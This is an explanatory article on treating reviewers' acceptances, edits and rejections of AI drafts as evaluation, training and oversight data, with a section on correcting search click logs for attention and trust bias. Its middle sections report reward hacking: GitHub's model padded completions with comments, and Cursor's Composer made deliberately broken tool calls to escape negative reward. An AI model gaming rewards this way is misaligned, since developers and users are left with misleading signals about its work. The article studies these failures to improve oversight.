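# Human corrections of AI drafts as an evaluation and oversight signal

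## What correction logs record and what they are used for

Many AI systems draft replies, code, translations or reports that a person then accepts, changes or throws away. A correction log stores both the draft and what the person did to it. Companies and hospitals use these logs to score their models, to train new ones, and as evidence that people remain in charge. All of these uses assume that a reviewer's decision shows whether the draft was any good. That depends on how closely the reviewer read it, which most logs don't record.

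Replies to patient messages are a well-studied example. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counted 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025, with live trials mainly in the message inbox of Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a portal message from a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who was worried about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medication might require some adjustment in diet. A physician deleted that and asked whether she might be pregnant.

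Comparing the AI draft with the physician's corrected version shows which advice the physician thought unsuitable and what the physician wanted instead. If a busier colleague had sent the draft unchanged, the log would contain only that draft, marked as accepted, with no sign that a question was missing.

How much of a correction is recorded depends on the software. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied a Dutch hospital where clinicians saw the patient's message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply. They could not send a draft directly, because the hospital required a review first. An audit log (the automatic record of who opened or sent what, and when) showed how long clinicians took between last viewing the message and starting the reply, and between starting the reply and sending it. The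 portal in NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* had a third option, the clinician's usual reply screen. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study that sorted physicians' decisions into send, edit or reject.

Wherever people review AI drafts, they accept, edit or reject them. A *draft* is whatever the system proposes, and the *reviewer* is the person who decides what happens to it. *Acceptance* means the reviewer lets the draft through unchanged. An *edit* changes part of the draft and keeps the rest, and a *rejection* keeps none of it. The *correction log* stores the drafts and the reviewers' decisions.

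*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) divides a full log entry into three parts: the context, the draft, and the text as the user left it. The context is everything the system had to work from, such as the request, the existing document or a calendar. If the user changes nothing, the paper calls this an "empty edit". Other logs record much less. The code-completion plug-in in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* reports only whether the programmer accepted a suggestion.

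Even a full entry leaves out the reviewer's reasons. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues print a real pair of texts about a patient with norovirus who had to send in a stool sample. The draft said the virus can stay in the stool for up to three weeks and it would be best to wait until then. The clinician's reply opened with sympathy, advised waiting four weeks, named the test and explained what might follow from a high result. The two texts alone don't show whether the clinician thought three weeks was wrong or just preferred to allow extra time.

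### The same pattern in other work

Programmers who use AI code suggestions review drafts all day, mostly without thinking of it as reviewing. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that predicts what the programmer will do next and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company has a very large record of what its users accept and reject.

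An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Its draft is a proposed action, which the reviewer approves or rejects. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, used to work mainly this way. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check now screens actions by default on several plans, partly because the company suspected that many users were approving by reflex. When the check decides, there is no human decision to log. The agent goes back to asking a person if the check blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

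Translators have been correcting machine drafts for longer than most professions, and they call this work post-editing. Doctors now correct notes that software drafts from recordings of consultations, and police officers correct drafts of incident reports. KVPR (2025), a Californian public radio station, describes Draft One, which turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a report for the officer to revise. A Californian law of October 2025 requires police to preserve the original draft. Without such a rule, an agency could keep only the final report, and nobody could reconstruct what the officer had changed.

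These reviewers differ in how well they can check the AI's output. The police officer was at the scene and can check the draft against memory. The programmer can run the code. A clinician answering a message may know the patient well or may be covering for a colleague, and the person approving an agent's command may not know what the command does. Four logs with identical columns can therefore contain very different amounts of information about errors.

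### Three uses of one log

To evaluate a model from correction logs, someone has to treat the reviewers' decisions as *ground truth*, the correct answers against which the model is scored. In the nausea case, the physician's question would be the ground truth and the dietary advice would count as a miss. The usual measures are how often clinicians use the drafts and how much they change them. Sarah Preum, who co-led the Dartmouth research, used the amount of editing to measure whether the tool helps with workload. Workload is easier to measure from a log than accuracy is, because an edit is itself work. To estimate accuracy from edits, an evaluator also needs to know what share of the errors led to an edit. If reviewers fix only half of the errors, a simple count of edits will understate the model's error rate by half.

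Training requires information about what the model should do instead, which a score doesn't provide. Misra and colleagues point out that one edited draft can be used for training in three ways. The corrected text can serve as an example to imitate, the pair of texts can serve as a preference for the user's version over the model's, and the amount of editing can serve as a penalty to reduce. This penalty is close to a *reward*, a number assigned to each of the model's actions during training so that it learns to favor actions that score well. Cursor's simplest reward is positive for an accepted suggestion, negative for a rejected one, and zero when the model suggests nothing.

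A correction also has to be something the model could have produced from its inputs. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a clinician who adds recent lab results that the model was never given. The edit is correct and improves the note, but a model that learns to imitate it may learn to invent plausible lab results. The pregnancy question seems safer to learn from, since thinking to ask it required little more than the patient's age, sex and complaint.

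When correction logs are used to assess oversight, the question is whether a human would have stopped an error, so the reviewer is being tested as much as the model. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers consider the review of outputs key to overseeing any AI system, and organisations publicly rely on that idea. For example, *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that UC San Diego Health tells patients that a named physician "reviewed and edited" a partly automatic message. A log can show whether the physician edited the message, but it is much weaker evidence that the physician reviewed it.

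*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the edit rate, the rejection rate and the time taken to approve among the evidence that human approval of an agent's actions is real. It warns that if approvals are pro forma, the agent in practice has more autonomy than the firm's policy allows. To tell real approval from pro forma approval, an overseer needs cases where the draft was wrong and the reviewer had the chance to catch it. A log from a nearly faultless model contains few such cases, however diligent its reviewers were.

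If a hospital's log shows that clinicians sent 98 of 100 AI drafts unchanged, an evaluator might conclude that the model is excellent. Someone training the next model has two corrections to learn from, and can treat the other 98 drafts as examples of good replies only if someone actually checked them. The person responsible for oversight can't tell from the acceptance rate whether the clinicians read carefully and found little to fix or had stopped checking.

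### The case for learning from ordinary use

People who favour correction logs first point to their low cost. The standard alternative is to hire annotators to write model answers or choose between pairs of outputs, and their work usually needs a quality check. Collecting edits requires neither the hiring nor the check. Misra and colleagues stress that users generate edits naturally as they work, so the supply grows with the use of the product. Edits are also easy to give when the draft is nearly right, because the user only has to change a few words.

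Annotators and users also have different motives. An annotator judges a text that someone else will use, or that nobody will, while a user who edits an email is about to send it. Misra and colleagues infer from this stake that users' edits will be of reasonable quality. That seems fair for the changes users make, but they may not make every change the draft needs, because they also want to finish quickly. The reviewer also isn't always the person with the most at stake. If a reply to a patient is wrong, for example, the patient bears most of the harm.

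Real use also contains things that a test environment leaves out. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, makes this argument for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Developers train such agents mostly in simulated environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Learning from real users avoids guessing how they behave. GitHub reasons similarly about Copilot, its coding assistant. Since April 2026 it has used data from individual subscribers for training unless they opt out, and its list of that data begins with the outputs that users accepted or modified.

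Finally, edits are more detailed than ratings. A developer can learn from a thumbs-down only that something was wrong with a draft, whereas an edit shows where the problem was and what an expert put there instead. Edits can also reveal preferences that users would not have thought to include in their instructions, perhaps because they were unaware of them. Jeong and colleagues describe expert edits as in theory ideal supervision for a model, although they warn against training on raw edits.

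The case is a good one, and most of it concerns drafts that somebody changed.

### What an untouched draft means

Misra and colleagues measure how deficient a draft was by how much it was edited, so an unedited draft gets the best possible score. That score is right if the reviewer read the draft carefully and there was nothing to fix.

The reviewer may also have sent the draft without reading it closely enough to notice an error. The draft may still be good, but its acceptance isn't evidence that it is. Requiring a review before sending doesn't ensure careful reading, because software can check only that someone opened the message. Timestamps are of limited help, because a long pause doesn't necessarily mean careful reading. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues excluded messages where more than ten minutes passed between the last view and the start of the reply, reasoning that the clinician had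 probably been interrupted or was doing something else.

A reviewer may also read the draft and still miss an error, perhaps because they lack the fact that would expose it or because the sentence sounds right. Omissions are probably the hardest errors to catch. The reply to the woman with nausea could be inadequate even if all its dietary advice was correct, because it left out a question. Nothing on the screen would draw the reviewer's attention to that omission.

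All three cases produce the same entry in the log. Later events sometimes distinguish them, as when accepted code fails a test the next morning, but a poor reply to a patient may never be discovered. The problem also affects drafts that the reviewer did edit, since a clinician who rewrites the first sentence may have skimmed the rest. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) identifies the risk that low-quality elements of a draft reach the patient because nobody edited them.

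Search engineers faced the same difficulty years earlier with clicks. A click seems to show that the user favours a result, and *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) lists advantages of clicks that would apply equally to correction logs: they are cheap to collect, timely, and reflect what the user wanted. But people mostly look at the top of the page. A result far down the list may get no clicks because it is irrelevant or because nobody saw it, and the click log looks the same either way. A missing click counts against a search result, whereas a missing correction counts in favour of a draft, but in both cases it is unclear whether anyone looked. Search engineers responded by estimating how likely users were to look at each position and adjusting the click data accordingly.

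## Deciding what each acceptance, edit and rejection says

Before analyzing reviewed drafts, someone has to decide what counts as one correction, how to measure its size, and what to record when the reviewer does nothing. The people who build the software usually make these decisions before any analyst sees the data, and their choices can greatly change how good a model appears. A click is a single event, so search engineers could skip these decisions and start by asking whether anyone had looked at the result.

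### What counts as one correction

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI drafts of clinical notes with the versions clinicians finalised at a Californian medical centre. The researchers sampled 200 edited notes and found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in a word-by-word comparison. They then grouped neighbouring changes into the smallest run of whole sentences that contained them, which left 713 edits. The number of corrections is therefore 200, 713 or 1,804, depending on whether one counts edited notes, grouped edits or individual changes.

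Counting whole drafts is easiest, but it makes a draft with one changed comma look as bad as one the clinician rewrote. Counting words splits a single correction into several. One clinician in the study changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" (Keppra is an epilepsy drug, and BID means twice a day), which corrects one dose but replaces two words. Counting sentences is a compromise, though it can lump a corrected dose together with a new abbreviation.

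Jeong and colleagues use the "atomic edit" as their unit, meaning the smallest change with a single intent. If a clinician corrects a drug's name in three places for the same reason, that is one atomic edit. This is probably the best unit for estimating how many errors a model makes, but it requires inferring the intent, which in practice another language model does. People find such judgements hard too. When eight trained coders labelled what kind of change each edit in the Irvine sample made, their agreement was 0.568 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

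### Acceptance rates

The acceptance rate, a standard measure for code suggestions, is the share of suggestions users accepted out of all those they accepted or rejected. It depends on how soon after acceptance it is measured. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) covers a tool that suggests automation scripts. Users initially accepted 65.9% of its suggestions, but the rate falls to 49.1% if an acceptance counts only when the user later changes less than half of the suggestion. Users therefore rewrote or deleted at least half of the text in about a quarter of the suggestions they had accepted.

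A company can also raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). That is still an improvement, since programmers got about the same help with fewer interruptions. But someone who saw only the acceptance rate might think the model had become much better at writing code.

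Acceptance also depends on the person. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 66,329 suggestions at a large technology company and built a small neural network to predict, before a suggestion appeared, whether the developer would accept it. It was right 92% of the time on a balanced test set. Two of its most useful inputs were the developer's past acceptance rate and the version of the code editor. Accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor, although the company said that newer versions were paired with newer models. The newer models may have been worse, or people who don't update their editors may accept more suggestions, and an acceptance rate can't show which explanation is right. A programmer's state of mind probably matters too, but telemetry doesn't capture it, as *When to Show a Suggestion?*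 (2023) points out.

### GitHub's change of metric

GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (October 2025) explains that the company changed course because this measure could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. A suggestion that closes a bracket, for example, is nearly always right but saves almost no work. An earlier paper, *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024), cites a finding by Mozannar and colleagues that optimising for acceptance rate led to shorter and typically less useful suggestions.

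GitHub therefore added other measures, including accepted-and-retained characters, which is the amount of suggested text that stays in the final code. An accepted bracket now counts for one character, while a useful function might count for 300. The company reported that its new model produced 20% more accepted-and-retained characters than before and had a 12% higher acceptance rate.

An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties, wrote completions that were too long and full of comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It responded by limiting comments and penalising unnecessary ones. GitHub doesn't identify which part of the reward caused the problem, but a model could inflate a count of retained characters in the same way,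 because unnecessary comments don't stop code from running and many programmers won't bother to delete them.

GitHub concluded that it should monitor several measures at once. It also checks whether suggested code builds and passes tests, which doesn't depend on any user's reaction. But when it announced that it would train on individual subscribers' data, it still cited acceptance rates as evidence, saying they had risen in internal tests with data from Microsoft employees, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*.

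### Edit distance

For prose, a common measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. It gives every word or character equal weight.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) gives examples of errors that physicians at UC Davis Health found in AI-drafted notes. One draft included the phrase "increase dose if symptoms improve", which contradicted the treatment plan. If the plan was to decrease the dose, the physician would have to change only one word, or 0.5% of a 200-word note. A colleague who rephrased 60 words of correct prose as a matter of taste would change 30% of a note that length, so the stylistic edit would have sixty times the edit distance of the dosing correction.

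Percentages are also hard to compare across studies, because studies divide by different things. At UC Davis, the software vendor divided the number of word edits by the length of the final note. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* counts characters and divides by the length of the draft or the final text, whichever is longer. The two methods roughly agree when a clinician only adds text. But if a clinician cuts a 200-word draft to 50 words, the second method gives about 75%, while the vendor's formula gives 300% unless someone caps it. A hospital that compares two products on "percentage edited" should first check which denominator each figure uses.

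Machine translation researchers have used such measures for longer. In the mid-2000s, they introduced the translation edit rate, which divides the number of word edits by the length of a reference translation and counts a moved phrase as a single edit. In a variant called the human-targeted rate, an annotator corrects the machine's output with as few changes as possible until it is fluent and has the right meaning. This instruction makes the rate interpretable, because the annotator is supposed to make every necessary correction and no others. A physician finishing notes at the end of a clinic has no such instruction and may well leave an error in place while rewriting a good sentence.

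In the UC Davis pilot, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, but the averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave all 26 drafts they rated the maximum quality score of 4.00. Yet in a separate set of 21 notes from the same specialty, the median share of words changed was 34.4%, the highest of any specialty with data. These are small samples of different notes, so the contrast may be partly luck, but it would be hard to explain if edit distance mainly measured errors.

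A single edit distance also combines additions with deletions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, doctors added 18,140 words to the AI's notes and deleted only 2,274. Most of the editing added material the draft lacked, and a developer would respond to that differently than to 20,000 words of false statements.

People also edit drafts for different reasons. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* edited to protect the accuracy of the record, but also to add detail for their specialty, meet coding and legal standards, and make notes more professional and easier to review. An edit made to meet billing code requirements isn't evidence that the draft was false.

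Edit distance is still useful for noticing change. Taylor proposes watching the shares of heavily edited and unedited notes, because a shift in either could show that physicians have become more or less vigilant. In a 2026 preprint, Garcia-Agundez and colleagues monitor edits to AI-written medical documents with lexical, semantic and clinical distances. Jeong and colleagues, who summarise that work, consider these distances coarse proxies for clinically meaningful edits because they don't identify what content the clinician changed.

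Editing time avoids some of these problems. It counts the two minutes a physician spends checking a dose and leaving it unchanged, which edit distance records as zero. But it also depends on typing speed, interruptions and the length of the text, and a serious error such as a reversed dose takes only a moment to fix. Editing time therefore reflects workload fairly well but is a poor measure of how bad the draft was.

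### The rule for silence

A programmer who ignores a code suggestion gives no explicit answer, so the software needs a rule for when to count the suggestion as rejected. RLinf's plug-in reports a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes any other edit. The plug-in in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) waits for 30 seconds of inactivity instead. If a programmer studies a suggestion for twelve seconds and then presses Tab, the 30-second rule records an acceptance, but RLinf's plug-in has already reported a rejection. A short limit penalises suggestions that take time to read, which are often longer.

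Very fast rejections are doubtful evidence too. Pilot studies for *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) indicated that programmers who dismissed a suggestion within 0.3 seconds did so blindly, so the researchers counted these dismissals separately. Someone typing quickly may dismiss many suggestions this way without forming an opinion of them.

A programmer who keeps typing instead of accepting a suggestion may even agree with it. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) trained a model on records of a code editor's completion menu. It treated a session as ground truth only if the programmer picked an item from the menu or typed it out by hand. RLinf's rule would count typing out the suggested code as a rejection. The paper left all other sessions out of the training data, which avoids false rejections but means the model learns only from cases where the menu already contained the right answer.

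Even a deliberate rejection can have more than one cause. *A Transformer-Based Approach* distinguishes cases where the model couldn't produce a good suggestion from cases where the user didn't want one at that moment. A rejected suggestion may also have helped, for instance by reminding the programmer of a function's name even though the arguments were wrong.

These labels affect what a model learns. In the simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues use to explain Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

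0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so the model gains by showing it only when *p* is above 25%. Now suppose that programmers notice half of the suggestions and the log counts the unnoticed half as rejected. To break even, a suggestion needs a 50% chance of acceptance among the people who notice it. The model would learn to withhold many suggestions that users wanted.

Discarding awkward events can teach a model to produce them. When Cursor began training its coding agent Composer on users' reactions, it threw out cases where the agent had called a tool incorrectly. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a broken call never received a negative reward. Cursor now counts those calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues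 report that Cursor had to change the reward again.

A draft of a patient message or report counts as accepted if it is left unchanged, so inattention raises the score of a model that drafts medical replies, whereas it lowers the score of a model that suggests code.

### What clinicians' edits contain

A log can have a good unit and a sensible rule for silence and still mislead, because an edit may have little to do with the model's abilities. The most detailed evidence comes from Jeong and colleagues, several of whom worked at Abridge, a company that makes software for drafting notes from recorded consultations. They studied 30,000 de-identified encounters from more than 50 specialties across the United States, concentrating on the part of the note that gives the clinician's assessment and plan. They classify edits along three axes:

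- *Clinical or non-clinical.* A clinical edit changes medical content. It might correct a fact, supply an omission, cut something inessential, replace "antibiotics" with "vancomycin", or make a diagnosis sound less certain. A non-clinical edit changes only format or style.
- *Grounded or ungrounded.* A clinical edit is grounded if the material given to the model supports it. An edit that adds lab results the model never received is ungrounded, even if the results are correct.
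- *Global or personal.* Most clinicians would make a global edit. A personal edit reflects one clinician's habits, such as a preference for bullet points.

The researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit. A language model flagged 57% of the notes, and one of the researchers checked a random 20 of those and confirmed 80%, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 45.6%. Because the check covered only 20 notes, the true figure could easily be anywhere from a third to a half. The estimate also leaves out ungrounded edits in notes the model didn't flag. Even a third would be a lot for anyone planning to use the corrected notes as model answers.

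### Training on raw and filtered edits

The 30,000 encounters are proprietary and no comparable set of clinicians' edits is public, so the researchers built a partly artificial dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. Three small open models each drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays from the earlier notes. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary a clinician had written. Nurse practitioners reviewed 25 of these simulated edits and found all of them reasonable.

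Next, the researchers *fine-tuned* the models, which means they trained them further, on the edited summaries. In one version they used the raw edits. In another, GPT-5.5 first split the changes into atomic edits, labelled them, and reversed the ungrounded ones. They ran the fullest set of comparisons on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba:

| Training data | Overlap with the clinician's medical terms (0 to 1) | Accuracy against the patient's earlier notes (1 to 5) |
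|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.25 | 3.4 |
| Raw edits | 0.38 | 1.9 |
| Half of the ungrounded edits reversed | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| All identified ungrounded edits reversed | 0.37 | 3.3 |

Training on raw edits made the summaries more like a clinician's but much less faithful to the records. Filtering kept over 90% of the improvement in overlap and restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. The other two models also became less faithful when trained on raw edits. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten admissions and judged the model trained on raw edits to be worse grounded than the original in eight. They judged the model trained on filtered edits to be at least as well grounded as the original in nine.

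An evaluator who measured only overlap would have called the raw edits a success. The problem isn't limited to editing, because fine-tuning on summaries that clinicians wrote from scratch also made the models less faithful.

The filter depends on GPT-5.5 sorting the edits correctly. Its labels matched the experts' on 75% of edits for the clinical axis and on 75% to 80% for grounding, depending on which model had written the draft. For global versus personal edits, they matched on only 13 of 25 (52%), which is about chance. Experts also found that distinction hard, and all three annotators agreed on only 64% of the same edits. Reversing the supposedly personal edits gave mixed results, and for two of the models it reduced the improvement in overlap. A developer might reasonably filter for grounding and leave personal edits alone until there is a better way to identify them.

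Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the edits are simulated, that they cover one type of document, and that one language model both made and filtered them. Repeating the filtering with Claude Opus 4.8 still helped, but restored less of the lost accuracy. They add that MIMIC-III may lack notes that the clinicians had, which would make some grounded edits look ungrounded.

The simulated clinicians were also far more thorough than real ones. Their edits nearly tripled the average length of Qwen's drafts, from 107 words to 305, whereas physicians at UC Davis typically changed 9% of the words. Real logs contain fewer edits and many more uncorrected errors, so training on them would probably produce less benefit and less harm than in this experiment.

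### What a usable log has to store

Most of these problems are easier to handle if the log keeps raw events and they are interpreted later. Once software has recorded ten seconds of silence only as "rejected", nobody can apply a different rule. The Copilot telemetry in *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) had a separate, timestamped entry each time a suggestion was shown, accepted, rejected or browsed. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), a paper on students using code completion, also separates generating a suggestion from showing it, and tracks revisions after acceptance because students may accept a suggestion and then delete it.

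| Field | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| The full draft, and the version of the model that wrote it | To compare models and to recompute edits in a different unit |
| Everything the model was given | To tell grounded edits from ungrounded ones |
| When the draft appeared, and which parts were on screen | To separate drafts that people ignored from drafts they never saw |
| Every action with its time, including "no action" and what ended the wait | To change the rule for silence later |
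| The text as sent or signed, and again after a fixed period | To measure what people kept |
| A code for the reviewer, with role and software version | To separate differences between people from differences between drafts |
| Failed, withheld and abandoned outputs | To stop a model from improving its score by avoiding judgement |
| The reviewer's reason, where one is available | To tell an error from a preference or a billing requirement |
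| A mark on any deliberate test error | To keep tests out of the ordinary statistics |

Few logs record nearly this much. The industrial log that Jiang and colleagues used is one of the fuller ones and includes the preceding code, the suggestion, later modifications, timing and the editor's version. Asking reviewers for a reason every time would annoy them and probably produce careless answers, so asking a short question about a random sample of edits seems more realistic.

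Privacy is a reason to keep less data. The plug-in in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions* kept no code or prompts, which protects its users but means nobody can check afterwards whether an edit was grounded. A hospital could label its edits and then delete the texts, but it couldn't then correct any mistakes the labelling tool had made.

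## How search engines correct clicks for attention and trust

Even a log of every raw event records only what people did, and an evaluator also needs to know what they looked at. Search researchers first measured attention directly in a laboratory, then built a simple mathematical model of how attention leads to clicks. This model let them correct click logs from users without eye tracking.

### What people look at and what they click

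Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, asked Cornell students to answer ten questions using Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is. An eye tracker recorded where they looked on the results page. The 29 students with usable recordings in the first phase looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. They paid much less attention to results below about the sixth, which most students had to scroll to see.

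The students didn't read everything above the result they clicked, either. Before clicking the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74% of the time. They looked at the result just below their click only about half the time. Someone who skips a result and clicks a lower one has therefore probably seen the skipped result and preferred something else, but may never have seen the results below the click.

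The first result may have got so many more clicks than the second because Google usually puts the better result first and the students recognized that it was better. Or they may have clicked it because Google had put it first. To test these explanations, the researchers ran a second phase in which a program intercepted Google's pages and changed the order of the results for some students. Of the 16 students with usable recordings, six saw Google's order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole page in reverse. None of them suspected any manipulation. Separate judges ranked the results by how relevant they looked.

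The table covers pages where a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges thought one was more relevant.

| Order shown | Clicked the better result when it was first | Clicked the better result when it was second |
|---|---|---|
| Google's order | 19 of 20 | 2 of 7 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 7 of 17 |

If the students had relied only on their own judgement, they would have picked the better result about equally often in both places. Joachims and colleagues conclude that users' trust in the search engine's order affects their clicks, which they call trust bias. The swapped pages make this more convincing because they put Google's top result in second place, whereas on Google's own pages a better result in second place might be only slightly better. The numbers are small, though, and each student contributed several clicks, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

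Relevance still affected clicks. When the researchers reversed the order of all the results on a page, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03, and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. Students also clicked less relevant results when the page as a whole was worse, so a click depends partly on the alternatives. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues) reports that students examined the degraded pages more closely but still did less well.

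In 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Position again influenced what the students looked at more than relevance did, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked. Google's top result received up to 80% of first clicks in its usual place, about 55% in second place and about half at the bottom of the page. Many of the students were studying library and information science, so they may search more carefully than most people. Trust bias therefore seems to vary between groups or over time, and a correction that fits one group of users may not fit another.

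### Weighting clicks by the chance of a look

Researchers first tried to avoid these biases by using clicks only as comparisons. If someone clicks the third result and skips the second, the third is probably better. In the first phase of the Cornell study, such comparisons agreed with the judges 81% of the time, not far below the 89.5% rate at which the judges agreed with each other. But as Joachims and colleagues explain in their 2016 paper on biased feedback, such a comparison arises only when someone prefers a lower result to a higher one, so it always contradicts the existing order. A model trained on these comparisons tends to reverse the ranking.

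The 2016 paper instead uses the *examination model*, in which a user clicks a result only if they look at it and also judge it relevant. Let θ (theta) be the probability that a user looks at a given rank, which researchers call the *propensity*. Let γ (gamma) be the probability that a user would find the result relevant. If looking depends only on the rank, and relevance doesn't depend on the rank at all, then

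P(click) = θγ.

Suppose that users look at the sixth result 25% of the time and that 40% of them would find it relevant. If the search engine shows the page 100 times, about 25 users look at that result and 10 of them click. Dividing clicks by impressions gives a relevance of only 10%. To correct this, an engineer counts each click as 1/0.25 = 4 clicks, which gives 40 out of 100, the correct relevance. This works for any numbers. If θ is the probability that a user looks at the result (the propensity) and γ is its relevance, the expected value of a click divided by its propensity is θγ/θ = γ. The method is called *inverse propensity weighting*, and statisticians had already used it to study cause and effect without experiments.

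The engineer doesn't need to know whether a particular user saw a result. The recorded clicks also represent those that are missing because users didn't look at the result.

Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, point out that the proof needs at least three assumptions:

- *The click model is right.* Users click if they look at a result and find it relevant, and not otherwise.
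- *The propensities are known.* Someone has to measure or estimate how often users look at each rank.
- *All the propensities are above zero.* If users never look at a result, it gets no clicks, and no weight can turn zero clicks into an estimate.

Very small propensities can also make the estimate unstable. If users look at a rank 2% of the time, each click there counts as 50, so a few chance clicks can dominate the estimate. Engineers therefore often set a minimum, for example by treating every propensity below 10% as 10%. This is called clipping, and it makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating small propensities did little harm, while underestimating them could do a lot. If the true propensity is 10% and an engineer uses 2%, every click at that rank counts five times as much as it should.

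These simulations used a public set of Yahoo searches with human relevance ratings, from which artificial clicks were generated. A model trained on raw clicks eventually stopped improving, even when given more clicks. A model trained on weighted clicks kept improving and came close to the performance of one trained on all the human ratings. With little data, however, the model trained on raw clicks did better, because the weights add noise.

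They also ran a live test on a search engine for scientific articles. They trained a new ranking on 21 days of clicks, then mixed its results with those of the engine's hand-tuned ranking to see which ones people clicked. The new ranking did significantly better. This result is more persuasive than the simulations, because real people don't necessarily behave like the examination model.

### Adding trust to the model

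The examination model deals with attention but not with trust. Under that model, nobody clicks an irrelevant result, whereas the Cornell students often clicked the worse of two results because it was at the top. Agarwal and colleagues proposed a fuller model in 2019, which Vardasbi and colleagues adopt. It has two new quantities, and both can differ from rank to rank:

- ε⁺ is the probability that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks it.
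- ε⁻ is the probability that a user who looks at an irrelevant result clicks it anyway.

The probability of a click is then

P(click) = θ(ε⁺γ + ε⁻(1 − γ)).

Multiplying this out gives

P(click) = αγ + β, where α = θ(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θε⁻.

Here β is the click rate that a completely irrelevant result would get at that rank, and α is how much the click rate rises as relevance goes from zero to one. A function of this form, a multiple of its input plus a constant, is called *affine*.

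Joachims and colleagues prove that weighted clicks still lead to the best ranking despite false clicks if ε⁺ and ε⁻ are the same at every rank, because false clicks then add the same amount to every result's weighted clicks. Someone estimating the share of results that are relevant, or the share of AI drafts that contain errors, would still need to subtract that amount. Trust bias is harder to deal with because the amount is larger at the top of the page.

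Consider an invented case where two results both have a true relevance of 0.5. One is at rank 1, where everyone looks (θ = 1), everyone who finds a relevant result clicks it (ε⁺ = 1), and 40% of those who look at an irrelevant result click it out of trust (ε⁻ = 0.4). The other is at rank 5, where half of users look (θ = 0.5) and nobody clicks an irrelevant result (ε⁺ = 1, ε⁻ = 0). The expected click rates are

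rank 1: 1 × (1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.70

rank 5: 0.5 × (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 0.25.

Inverse propensity weighting divides these by 1 and 0.5, which gives 0.70 and 0.50. This corrects for users looking less often at rank 5, but not for the false clicks at rank 1.

### Why no weighting can remove trust bias

Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no choice of weights can fix this unless the engineer already knows how relevant the results are. Their proof uses one query and two documents that always appear in the same order. A correct method has to give the two documents equal scores exactly when they are equally relevant, for every possible level of relevance.

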